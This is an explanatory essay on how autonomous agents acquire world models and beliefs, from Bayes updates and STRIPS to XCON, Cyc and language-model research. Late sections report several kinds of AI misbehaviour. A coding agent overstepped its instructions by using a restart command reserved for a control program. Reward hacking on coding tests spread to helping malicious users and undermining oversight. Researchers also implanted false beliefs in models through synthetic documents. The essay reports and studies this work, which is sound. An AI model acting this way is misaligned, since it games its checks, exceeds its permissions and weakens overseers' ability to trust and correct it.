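# How autonomous agents acquire world models and beliefs: hand-written knowledge, simulation and live experience

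## What are an agent's world model and beliefs, and where can they come from?

An autonomous agent perceives its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and a program that books flights through a web browser. To choose well, an agent needs a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to, and a belief, which is its estimate of the current situation. Engineers can write this knowledge by hand, or the agent can learn it by practising in a simulation or from its real work. These methods differ in the resources they require and the errors they leave in the agent's knowledge.

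### The terms

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use "world model" loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and networks that predict actions along with images. Zhu clarifies the terms with a standard framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent usually cannot see the state, but receives an observation, such as a camera image, which may be incomplete or wrong. It then takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the old state and the action. A policy, which can be three lines of code or a network with billions of parameters, is the rule that turns the agent's observations and actions so far into its next action.

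A world model is whatever lets the agent predict what will follow from a situation and an action. In the simplest case, it is a table or formula that approximates P(s′ | s, a). An agent that depends on sensors also needs to model how often each sensor gives each reading in each state. A belief is what the agent takes to be true of its current situation, often a probability for each possible state.

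Suppose a delivery robot is in front of a door. The state is "open" or "closed", the observation is a sensor reading, and the robot can push the door or drive through. A simple policy is to drive through once the robot's belief that the door is open exceeds 90%.

### How a belief changes

The robot starts with a belief of 50% that the door is open. Its sensor reports "open" for 80% of open doors and for 30% of closed ones, and it now reports "open". Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, gives the new belief:

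P(open | report) = P(report | open) × P(open) / P(report)

The chance that the door is open and the sensor reports "open" is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance that the door is closed and the sensor still reports "open" is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The overall chance of an "open" report is therefore 0.55, and after such a report the agent's belief that the door is open rises from 50% to 0.4/0.55, or about 73%.

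This is the update step. In Zhu's account, it alternates with a prediction step, in which the agent uses its world model to revise its belief for the likely effects of an action. Suppose a push opens a closed door half the time and never shuts an open one. After a push, and before any new reading, the agent's belief that the door is open rises from 73% to about 86%, because half of the 27% probability that it was closed shifts to open. The next reading then updates the new figure. Robots that track continuous quantities such as position use the same two steps, often with a Kalman filter, which gives an exact solution if the system is linear and the noise follows a bell curve.

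The result is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. Suppose that in this building, with its glass doors and low sun, the sensor actually reports "open" for 60% of open doors and 50% of closed ones. One "open" report then justifies a belief of only 0.3/0.55, or about 55%, which is hardly better than chance. The error grows with repeated reports. After three "open" reports in a row with independent errors, a robot using the wrong figures would be 95% confident that the door is open, when the right figures justify only 63%. Under the 90% policy, it would drive at the door, even though the door is closed in more than a third of such cases, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

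The door is a stock example in robotics teaching, and there too the answer depends on the figures used. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use rates of 60% and 30% and arrive at 67%. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, which draws on the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*, reaches 75% after one reading. The Washington slides also explain that the calculation is done in this direction because the chance of a reading given the door's state is often easier to get than the chance of the state given the reading. An engineer can prop a door open and count readings, but how often an "open" report is true also depends on how many doors in the building are open.

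An agent can also form a wrong belief by applying a built-in rule to a faulty sensor reading. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) describes a car that must turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle. The turn is safe if the other vehicle is fast and will clear the junction first, and dangerous if it is slow. The car has built-in rules that red cars are fast and blue ones are slow, but its colour sensor swaps the two colours at a distance. It therefore sees a slow blue car as red and believes the turn is safe. The car has to move forward before it can turn, and the sensor works at close range, so there is time to correct the belief.

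### Three routes to the same number

Where could the robot get the figures of 60% and 50%?

One source is hand-written knowledge, the facts, rules, maps, models or instructions that people state explicitly and put into the agent. Any figures in it might come from a data sheet or a guess. Cornell University (2025) course slides on range finders, which are sensors that measure distance, give two ways to set the parameters of the sensor model. An engineer can "guesstimate" them or fit them to data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded readings most probable.

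The figures could also come from simulation, where the robot practices in an artificial environment. Engineers build a virtual building, send a virtual robot past ten thousand doors and count how often its sensor reports "open" for open and closed doors. This is easy because the program holds the true state of every door. But if the programmer wrote the virtual sensor to report "open" for 80% of open doors and 30% of closed ones, ten thousand trials will return 80% and 30%. The simulation produces new information only where the sensor's reading follows from other things the programmer modeled correctly, such as how light reflects off glass. The difference between the simulation and the real building is called the reality gap.

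Or the robot could keep count in the building while it makes deliveries. This is live learning, which means changing an agent's model, memory or policy with experience from its real work. The counts now come from the doors and lighting the robot actually works with. But the robot still has to find out afterwards whether each door was open, perhaps by trying to go through, and the counts build up slowly. After 100 open doors, an estimate near 60% still has a standard error of about five percentage points, and until then the robot has been acting on less reliable estimates. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from groups in Shanghai, Zhejiang and Singapore, lists the general drawbacks of learning from real interaction: trials are expensive, mistakes can be irreversible, feedback comes only after the act, and a company cannot easily run thousands of copies at once.

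When an agent learns something does not determine where the knowledge comes from. *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2025) distinguishes what happens "in the factory", before release, from what happens "on the job". In its example, a household robot leaves the factory able to navigate, handle objects and hold a basic conversation, then learns on the job who the people are and where they keep the whisks. But a robot can also gain real experience in the factory, if the company tests it in a mock-up kitchen before any customer owns one. Hand-written knowledge can also arrive on the job, such as when an engineer sends a corrected floor plan to a robot already at work.

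### What a good design would maximise

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez put the whole design problem in one line. Find the policy π that maximises

Σ V(π, w) P(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

A possible world here includes the state the robot is in, its objective and the laws by which that world changes. P(w) is the probability that the robot will meet that world, and V(π, w) is the value of what happens when it follows π there. Suppose that in nine buildings out of ten the sensor has the 80% and 30% rates, and in the tenth it has the 60% and 50% rates. A robot that drives through on a single "open" report will find the door open about 71% of the time on average across the buildings, but only 55% of the time in the tenth.

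Two features of the formula matter for comparing the routes. First, the policy takes the robot's entire history as input, so a robot that revises its sensor figures in each new building is following another policy π, and the formula counts any resulting improvement. Second, someone has to supply P(w). An engineer estimates it when writing rules for the expected buildings or choosing which buildings to simulate.

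Since nobody can carry out the maximisation exactly, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez judge a design method by four main criteria: how much engineering work it takes, including setting up simulations and gathering data; how much computation or practice time it takes in the factory; how well the robot performs once deployed, including how much training it needs for a new ability; and how much computation the robot needs while running. They add that people should be able to debug, understand and explain the robot's behaviour, and to give safety guarantees. These criteria conflict. A method that needs little engineering may need enormous computation, and a robot that works out each action afresh may need less training but respond more slowly. They propose engineering much of the structure and letting the robot learn the rest.

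### Recorded data, the fourth source

Most large models get their first knowledge from recorded text, video and demonstrations that others have made, rather than from hand-written knowledge, simulation or live experience. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe the usual procedure as pretraining on large generic datasets, then fine-tuning on data closer to the intended use. They write that such models learn "essentially nothing" after release. The network's parameters do usually stay fixed, but an agent built on a fixed network can still save notes and read them later, which counts as live learning.

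Text can teach a network about the world because much of it describes actions and their consequences. By learning to predict the next word, a network also practices predicting those consequences. Zhu explains that if a training sequence alternates observations and actions, predicting the next action trains a policy and predicting the next observation trains a world model. Both use the same method and the same network. Zhu also cautions that a network can produce plausible sequences and still be unreliable about unfamiliar actions or long chains of events.

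One limit of recordings is that they show only what their makers did. Dupoux and colleagues note that systems which learn purely by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation. A video may show a person walking up to a door and the door opening, but it may not show whether the person's approach, a hidden button or a guard opened it. An agent that can walk up to the door itself can find out. Internet video also won't contain the rate at which a particular robot's sensor misreads the doors in a particular building. People use the three routes to add to or correct what a pretrained model learned from recordings. They write instructions and maps for it, train it further in simulation, or let it learn from its work.

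### Models nobody wrote down

A table that lists how often a push opens a door is an explicit world model. An engineer can read it and change it, and a planning program can use it for any goal. If a network turns camera images directly into wheel speeds, whatever it has learned about doors is implicit in its policy. If a caretaker oils the hinges, one entry in the table changes. But as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez observe, a small change of that kind can alter the right action in a great many situations, and someone would have to retrain the policy to cover them.

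Could an agent be generally capable without any world model? The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that limits how far this can go. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities stay constant. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or either-or choices among such sequences, and on every one it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition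 probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the estimate comes from the agent's choices. Suppose the door falls shut after every push, and the agent is given a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over twenty pushes, the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so as k rises from 0 to 20, its choice switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near twenty times the true rate at which pushes open the door.

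For a transition with a probability of one half and goals up to 101 sub-goals deep, the bound is about 7 percentage points for a perfect agent and 10 points for one that guarantees only half the best possible success rate. So even a rather unreliable agent must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue long goals. But for a rare transition, with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for the perfect agent is more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard and have almost no information about that transition.

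*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), another version of the paper, reports a test of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that someone could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, but, as Richens and colleagues stress, it does not show that the agent plans with them. It does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate next outcome, and no one can recover any transition probabilities from those agents. It also does not show how the agent acquired the information.

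The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, but the robot at the door does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and then to agents that see only observations. The second extension is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true state of the world. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, and the best policy in the proof acts at random after its first action. If the goals refer instead to what the agent can observe, the guarantee no longer holds. In the extreme case where every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal without any model of the underlying states.

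## How far does hand-written knowledge take an agent?

Hand-written knowledge is the oldest of the three sources. If engineers state what each action does, a general planning program can combine the actions to reach goals that nobody prepared it for. The robot Shakey was an early demonstration of this.

### From statements to a plan

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. A large computer controlled it by radio. The reports that Nilsson (1984) collected in *Shakey the Robot* divide the system into five levels. The lowest level was the vehicle itself. The next two were simple commands, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera, and preprogrammed skills, such as pushing a box, with some error correction built in. At the fourth level, a planner called STRIPS arranged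 the skills into a plan, and at the fifth, a program called PLANEX carried out the plan and checked the results.

These programs shared a list of statements in formal logic. For example, INROOM(ROBOT, R1) means that the robot is in room R1, and CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) means that door D1 leads from room R1 to room R2. Shakey's builders called this list its world model, but it works as a belief because it describes the present situation. The robot takes every statement on the list to be true, with no probabilities attached.

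The part that predicts what actions will do is a set of operators, one for each kind of action. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give this operator for pushing an object b through a door d from room r1 to room r2:

- **Name:** PUSHTHRU(b, d, r1, r2)
- **Precondition:** INROOM(b, r1) and INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
- **Delete:** any statement about which room the robot or b is in
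- **Add:** INROOM(ROBOT, r2) and INROOM(b, r2)

A simpler operator, GOTHRU(d, r1, r2), moves the robot alone.

Suppose the robot is in R1, a box called BOX1 is in R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. No statement on the list puts a box in R1, so STRIPS looks for an operator that would add one, and finds that PUSHTHRU could bring BOX1 there. But PUSHTHRU requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so getting the robot into R2 becomes a new goal. GOTHRU would achieve that, and its preconditions already hold. STRIPS applies GOTHRU to the list, which replaces INROOM(ROBOT, R1) with INROOM(ROBOT, R2). Now the preconditions of PUSHTHRU hold too, and the plan is complete:

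GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1).

STRIPS worked out this plan itself, and it can use the same two operators to make plans for different rooms and boxes. In the list, D1 leads from R1 to R2, but the robot has to push the box from R2 to R1. STRIPS can find a plan only because Fikes and his co-authors included a rule that a door connecting x to y also connects y to x.

Real actions can fail, so PLANEX keeps a table of which statements must be true for each remaining part of the plan to work. If the robot is still in R1 after trying to go through the door, the conditions for the first step hold but those for the push do not, so PLANEX can try the first step again. If the robot is already in R2, PLANEX can go straight to the push. The system could also replace the particular rooms and boxes in a finished plan with variables and save the result as a single large operator for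 later problems. Reusing saved plans made planning faster, but the robot learned nothing new about what its actions do. If someone had described a push wrongly, every saved plan that used it would contain the same mistake.

### What an action leaves unchanged

When the robot goes through a door, the boxes in the other rooms stay where they are. A person takes this for granted, but it does not follow from a logical statement that the robot has moved. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, describe the difficulty in an earlier problem solver by Cordell Green, which did all its planning by proving theorems. Green's system needed a further statement for the boxes:

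If object u is at place x, and the robot then goes from y to z, u is still at x.

The program needed similar statements for other actions and other kinds of fact. With 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, it could need up to 1,000 statements, and it might have to apply them again after every step of every plan it considered. The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without all this work.

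STRIPS handles it by assuming that any statement an operator does not delete remains true, which is why PUSHTHRU takes only four lines. This convention avoids a great deal of searching, but whoever writes the operator must think of everything the action changes. Suppose a cup is on BOX1. PUSHTHRU does not mention cups, so after the push the robot will still believe that the cup is in R2.

Nilsson and Fikes dealt with one form of this problem. If the list includes a statement that two boxes are next to each other, and the robot moves one of them, that statement must be removed too. They stored each derived statement with the basic ones it depended on, so that the program could detect when the derived statement was no longer valid. But this only works for dependencies that someone has written down, and no one had written down that cups move with boxes. The approach lasted despite such limits.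 Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research concentrated on this simple formulation for many years and often used STRIPS's representation of actions.

### XCON: thousands of rules, half of them changing each year

Describing a few rooms and boxes takes only a few statements. XCON, a program that checked orders for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), better shows how much work it takes to write knowledge on a commercial scale. XCON had no sensors or motors, so it was not a full agent, but this separates the work of writing knowledge from the difficulty of seeing and moving.

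DEC let customers choose from so many components that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to find missing or incompatible parts in each order and work out where everything would go in the cabinets. DEC had tried to automate this with conventional software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a program, at first called R1, made of if-then rules. If the program is placing a certain kind of terminal interface and has found enough free slots for it, one rule makes it check that there is also enough panel space.

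McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how the rules accumulated. The first version took about three person-months, had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and he notes that handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts then checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Only two were at a level of detail that DEC's human configurers normally worked out. The project had taken less than a person-year, and DEC began to use the program regularly in January 1980.

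XCON was a commercial success. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every DEC computer and saved the company $25 million a year.

But DEC kept introducing new products, so people had to keep changing the rules. *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, reports that maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system. The DEC engineers who took over XCON were mostly not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it. DEC later set up a training programme for such work, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

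XCON had about 1,000 rules when DEC's engineers took over, and it grew to 2,500 within a few years. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is about 3,100 rules a year, four times as many as the whole program had contained when it passed its first test. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it. Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate, that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and considers the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach.

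If XCON saved anything like $25 million a year, the savings could pay for a lot of maintenance. XCON shows that hand-written knowledge can be worth its cost in a narrow and valuable task. That doesn't mean the same method would be affordable for a household robot, which would need to know about far more than one company's products.

### Cyc: writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat's early programs used rules of thumb to look for new ideas in mathematics and other fields. They made promising discoveries at first, but stalled once they had exhausted the rules he had given them. Lenat concluded that a program needs a large store of common sense to keep making discoveries, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to write one by hand. Its staff entered facts that reference books leave out because every reader knows them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once.

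By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained roughly 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. That is only about $7 per assertion, so the cost of each one was not the main obstacle. Cyc's uses were much narrower than its contents. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers search patient records, and other projects included a terrorism database and a program that helped children practise mathematics.

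Lenat had expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would read and learn the rest by itself. It never reached that point, so critics consider the project a failure by its own standard. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the approach, arguing that a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge, which a large language model cannot reliably do. They wanted to combine the two, for example by having Cyc check a language model's output.

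Cyc's critics and defenders are mostly talking about different things. Cyc did not grow by itself as planned, as its critics say, but explicit reasoning is still easier to check. Language models have weakened the original case for the project by learning a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone having to state it one fact at a time. The remaining case for Cyc is that its knowledge is easier to trust, though valid reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion if one of the assertions is false.

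### Why hand-written knowledge runs out

XCON was hard to maintain because the world kept changing, so a rule could be correct when someone wrote it and wrong a year later. Hiring more staff can solve that problem, though it costs money, but other problems are harder to solve that way.

People know many things they can't state. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out that humans lack the explicit knowledge to write a program that interprets images in general, or one that controls even a fairly simple robot in all the situations it would meet in a home. Experts may also leave out things they could state. McDermott got much of his knowledge by showing DEC's experts a bad configuration and asking what was wrong with it. They would explain the mistake, and often several related rules they had not mentioned before. This works when an expert can see the mistake and put the correction into words. It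 would not work nearly as well for balance, because a person can see that a robot is falling over but can't say what each motor should have done.

Exceptions are a separate problem, because people can usually state them once they come up. If two rules applied and one covered a more specific situation, R1 used that one, but someone still had to think of the exception and write the rule. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that programs of this kind rarely work out exceptions from first principles because such reasoning takes very small steps and was usually too slow for large practical problems. Engineers instead wrote ready-made tactics. These don't include the reasons why they work, so the program can't detect when those reasons no longer apply.

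A hand-written model also needs accurate information about the current state of the world. PUSHTHRU is useful only if the robot knows which room the box is in, and SRI made that easier by simplifying the rooms. The team painted the blocks plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, put a dark strip along the bottom of the walls and arranged the lighting to remove almost all shadows. They had first used black paint, but the range-finder needed more reflected light. The team described its progress towards general vision as "very small indeed", and a better planner would not have made up for the robot's inability to recognise an ordinary box in an ordinary office.

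These problems also explain where hand-written knowledge does well. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give space missions and nuclear reactors as examples, because the input signals are relatively simple and the programmers understand the possible situations in detail. The laws of motion that govern a spacecraft also stay the same, unlike a company's product line. XCON had a similar advantage early on because it started with the VAX-11/780. McDermott had nearly started with the PDP-11, another DEC product line. The task was almost identical in the abstract, but the PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if he had started with it, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

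Some newer systems still use hand-written knowledge. Driverless cars can use written road maps and traffic rules, and developers write principles for language models to follow.

### The Bitter Lesson and a reply to it

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argues in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. In his view, this helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress then levels off, and more general methods based on search and learning eventually overtake the program by using much more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

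Search is one of the general methods Sutton favors, and STRIPS is a search program, so his argument is mainly against the hand-written knowledge it searches through. His game examples only partly support that argument, because the chess and Go programs that won by search used a hand-written world model, in the form of exact rules for how each move changes the board. This worked because people invented those games and can state their rules completely, which nobody can do for a kitchen.

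Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez reply that a general-purpose robot faces too many combinations of objects, places and goals to learn them all as one problem. They propose that engineers divide the robot's software into modules, which learn separately and then work together. They say this can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a robot has to fetch ten kinds of object from ten kinds of storage place, past ten kinds of obstacle. There are 1,000 combinations, but if the robot can learn about objects, places and obstacles separately, it has only 30 things to learn. With six such factors, it would have 60 things to learn instead of a million.

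The saving depends on the factors being separate, and in grasping they are not. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez themselves explain that whether a grip will hold depends on the combined shapes of the object and the gripper, and on friction, weight and small details of the surface. If engineers divide such a problem in the wrong place, the modules will miss the interactions between its parts, and more data will not fix that.

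If Sutton is right, engineered structure should help robots at first but later limit them as computation gets cheaper. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's view instead implies that a single learned policy should need impractical amounts of experience as tasks become longer and more varied.

Walking and dexterous manipulation support Sutton's view. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge that learned policies substantially outperform more heavily engineered methods at these tasks and run fast enough for the rapid control the tasks require. Their acknowledgment is strong evidence because they argue for the other side. It also fits the problems described above, since people can't say how they keep their balance or turn a pen in their fingers, and the forces involved are hard to separate into modules.

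But walking does not test the reply's main point, because a robot that chooses its next movement many times a second can mostly do so without considering what it will do ten minutes later. Putting a box of sugar away may require the robot to open the pantry first, clear a shelf and avoid leaving anything in front of the door. In 2025, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez wrote that learned policies had not yet produced such broad competence outside games. The state of the field could change quickly, and their argument about how much data learning requires would hold only if learned systems kept needing that much.

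The two sides are also closer in practice than in their slogans. People who train a robot by reinforcement learning still choose its inputs, its rewards and the environments it practises in. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez include large pretrained language and vision models among their modules. SRI wrote Shakey's vision routines by hand, and few people would now do the same for a household robot. Over time, engineers have left more of the modules' contents to learning. They still disagree about whether engineers or learning should determine how the modules fit together.

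### A small seed that grows

Engineers could also write just enough knowledge for an agent to start learning, and leave it to learn the rest from experience. A European research project tried this with a system called AERA. *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) states that no system can learn efficiently from scratch in the real world, so the researchers wrote a starting set of knowledge, called a Masterplan, for each domain. The one for their early prototype takes up about twenty pages of the report, more than half of them on speech.

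The team then tested a later version, called S1, on conversation. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), by the same group, describes its seed. The seed contained a few commands, such as moving S1's hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and simple models of what they do. It also contained categories for what S1 could see and hear, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which meant getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question.

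When a goal succeeded unexpectedly or a prediction failed, S1 looked back at recent events and proposed models in which one of them led to the surprising result. For example, if someone put a cube on the table and the interviewer then said "thank you", S1 might propose that putting down an object leads to thanks. It replaced the particular cube with a variable so that the model could apply to other objects. It then tracked how often each model's predictions were correct and dropped the ones that did badly. An event that merely happened to come first could produce a false model, but S1 would tend to drop it after more experience.

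In the first experiment, S1 watched an interviewer ask another person to pick up cubes and spheres and move them around a virtual table. After about two and a half minutes and 17 turns of conversation, it could take either person's part without errors. It had learned, for example, that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to do it, knowledge that was not in its seed. In the second experiment, people discussed recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and S1 had no grammar to start with. It needed about 20 hours and 8,000 turns to reach error-free performance, nearly 500 times as much observation, which the team attributes to the sentences being more complex.

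One incident suggests that S1 was doing more than replaying what it had seen. The interviews had a time limit, and S1 had watched an interviewer interrupt as the end approached. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave unusually long answers early on, which S1 had never encountered. S1 predicted that the interview would run over and interrupted.

The zero-error results are impressive, but the test conditions favoured S1. In the first experiment it watched two of its own developers, and in the second it was tested with someone it had already observed. Its speech recogniser, which other engineers had built, could output only the 100 permitted words. The team thought the skills would transfer to other people and the design to other tasks, but did not test either in these experiments. S1 also learned mainly about causes it could observe. It could not work out hidden ones, and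 it did not run its own experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, favour agents that start with a few built-in abilities and learn the rest from the world and from people. They consider hand-built systems brittle and complain that only teams of experts can update them. But they report that the agents they favour had not surpassed the abilities of a child too young to walk well.

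## Can knowledge be written into a system that learns?

XCON applied its rules exactly as DEC's engineers had written them. People can also write statements for a trained network, but what the network does with them depends on what it has already learned. It may ignore a statement, repeat it without using it, or draw conclusions the author never intended.

People can give a large language model written instructions to read while it works, or train it on documents that assert a particular fact or set out how it should behave. They can also have a language model write a world model as a computer program, which then runs exactly as written.

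### Instructions the model reads while it works

A system prompt is text, such as a shop's returns policy, that a developer places ahead of the user's first message. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task, and the agent opens it when that kind of task comes up. Neither changes the network's parameters. If the returns policy changes, the developer edits a line and the next conversation uses the new policy. Notes that an agent writes for itself work the same way, though their content comes from experience.

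An agent does not always follow its written instructions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a coding agent that played simple computer games. Its instructions were to stop at the end of each level and leave the restart command to a separate control program. It sometimes continued into the next level, and occasionally found and used the restart command.

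Instructions can also have a strong effect that does not last. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model accept false facts. For each fact, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the best one. The model then used the false fact when it wrote code or made estimates. But it often dropped the claim when told to answer from common sense and first principles, or when another model argued with it. This hardly matters for an instruction such as a returns policy, but it matters more if the agent will meet people or documents that contradict its instructions.

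### Documents that assert a fact

Researchers who study language models use "belief" broadly, for any claim that a model consistently treats as true, including general facts that would belong to an agent's world model in the terms used so far. In 2025, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic showed that they could change such beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents as if a chosen claim were true, and researchers then train the target model on them. Afterwards, the target model behaved as if it believed all but the most implausible claims.

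Slocum and colleagues used a version of this method. One of their false claims is that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. A language model lists documents that could exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then writes and revises them. The team mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text. Adding the web pages and putting a tag at the start of each synthetic document makes the model less likely to mention cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

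A model could learn to repeat a false claim without using it for anything else, so the team tested 24 false facts in several ways. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones based on the network's internal activity.

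Most of the implanted facts passed the behavioural tests. In debates, the model often defended its claim with details from the documents. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

The implanted facts that failed were mostly those that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model with that implant used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong. It is hard to say whether such a model believes the law, since the answer depends on the test.

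A stricter probe, trained specifically to catch implanted falsehoods, found most of them. It missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before. But the later events are weak evidence for the method, because the model often treated them as plausible before it was trained on them.

An implanted fact can also change beliefs that nobody meant to change. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model revised related beliefs as expected, but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved more of the unrelated beliefs, but did not always revise the related ones. An engineer who changed a STRIPS operator could read what else it affected, but the side effects of an implanted fact can only be found by testing.

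### When a belief passes the tests and still fails

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave implanted beliefs a harder test by checking whether they would affect what a model learned later. Their test involved reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal without doing what the signal is supposed to measure. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests in this way can also start to misbehave more broadly, such as by helping malicious users or undermining oversight. Earlier research had found that telling the model in a prompt during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting can prevent the broader misbehavior, although the model still cheats.

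Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could give the same protection in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then passed belief tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, including the debates. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating was the way to score.

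The documents gave no protection against misaligned behaviour. On a combined measure of it, the four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the model that had learned to approve of reward hacking was more misaligned. The documents had already raised the score on one of the tests before the reinforcement learning, which accounts for part of the difference, but the result held when Jose and Stastny left that test out. The prompt did protect the model, keeping scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

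In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents said that reward hackers tend to judge ethical questions by consequences. After this model learned to cheat, it did make such judgments much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but cannot easily break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested one model in one training environment, and more or better documents might have a stronger effect. Even so, a developer who relied only on the belief tests would have expected the opposite result.

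### Documents that set out principles

Some developers write long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document can influence a model's beliefs about what kind of system it is and what it would do in a given situation, but only if the model trains on it or on examples written to fit it, or reads it at run time. Anthropic uses its constitution in training. Microsoft had not yet trained on its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct when it published the draft in September 2026, according to THE Journal's report *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft wants, but not yet of how its models behave.

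In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use a toy example to show how a document can change what a model learns from the same training data. They wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about one of the specifications, and then trained both on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The copy trained on the affordability documents then favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the copy trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on political questions.

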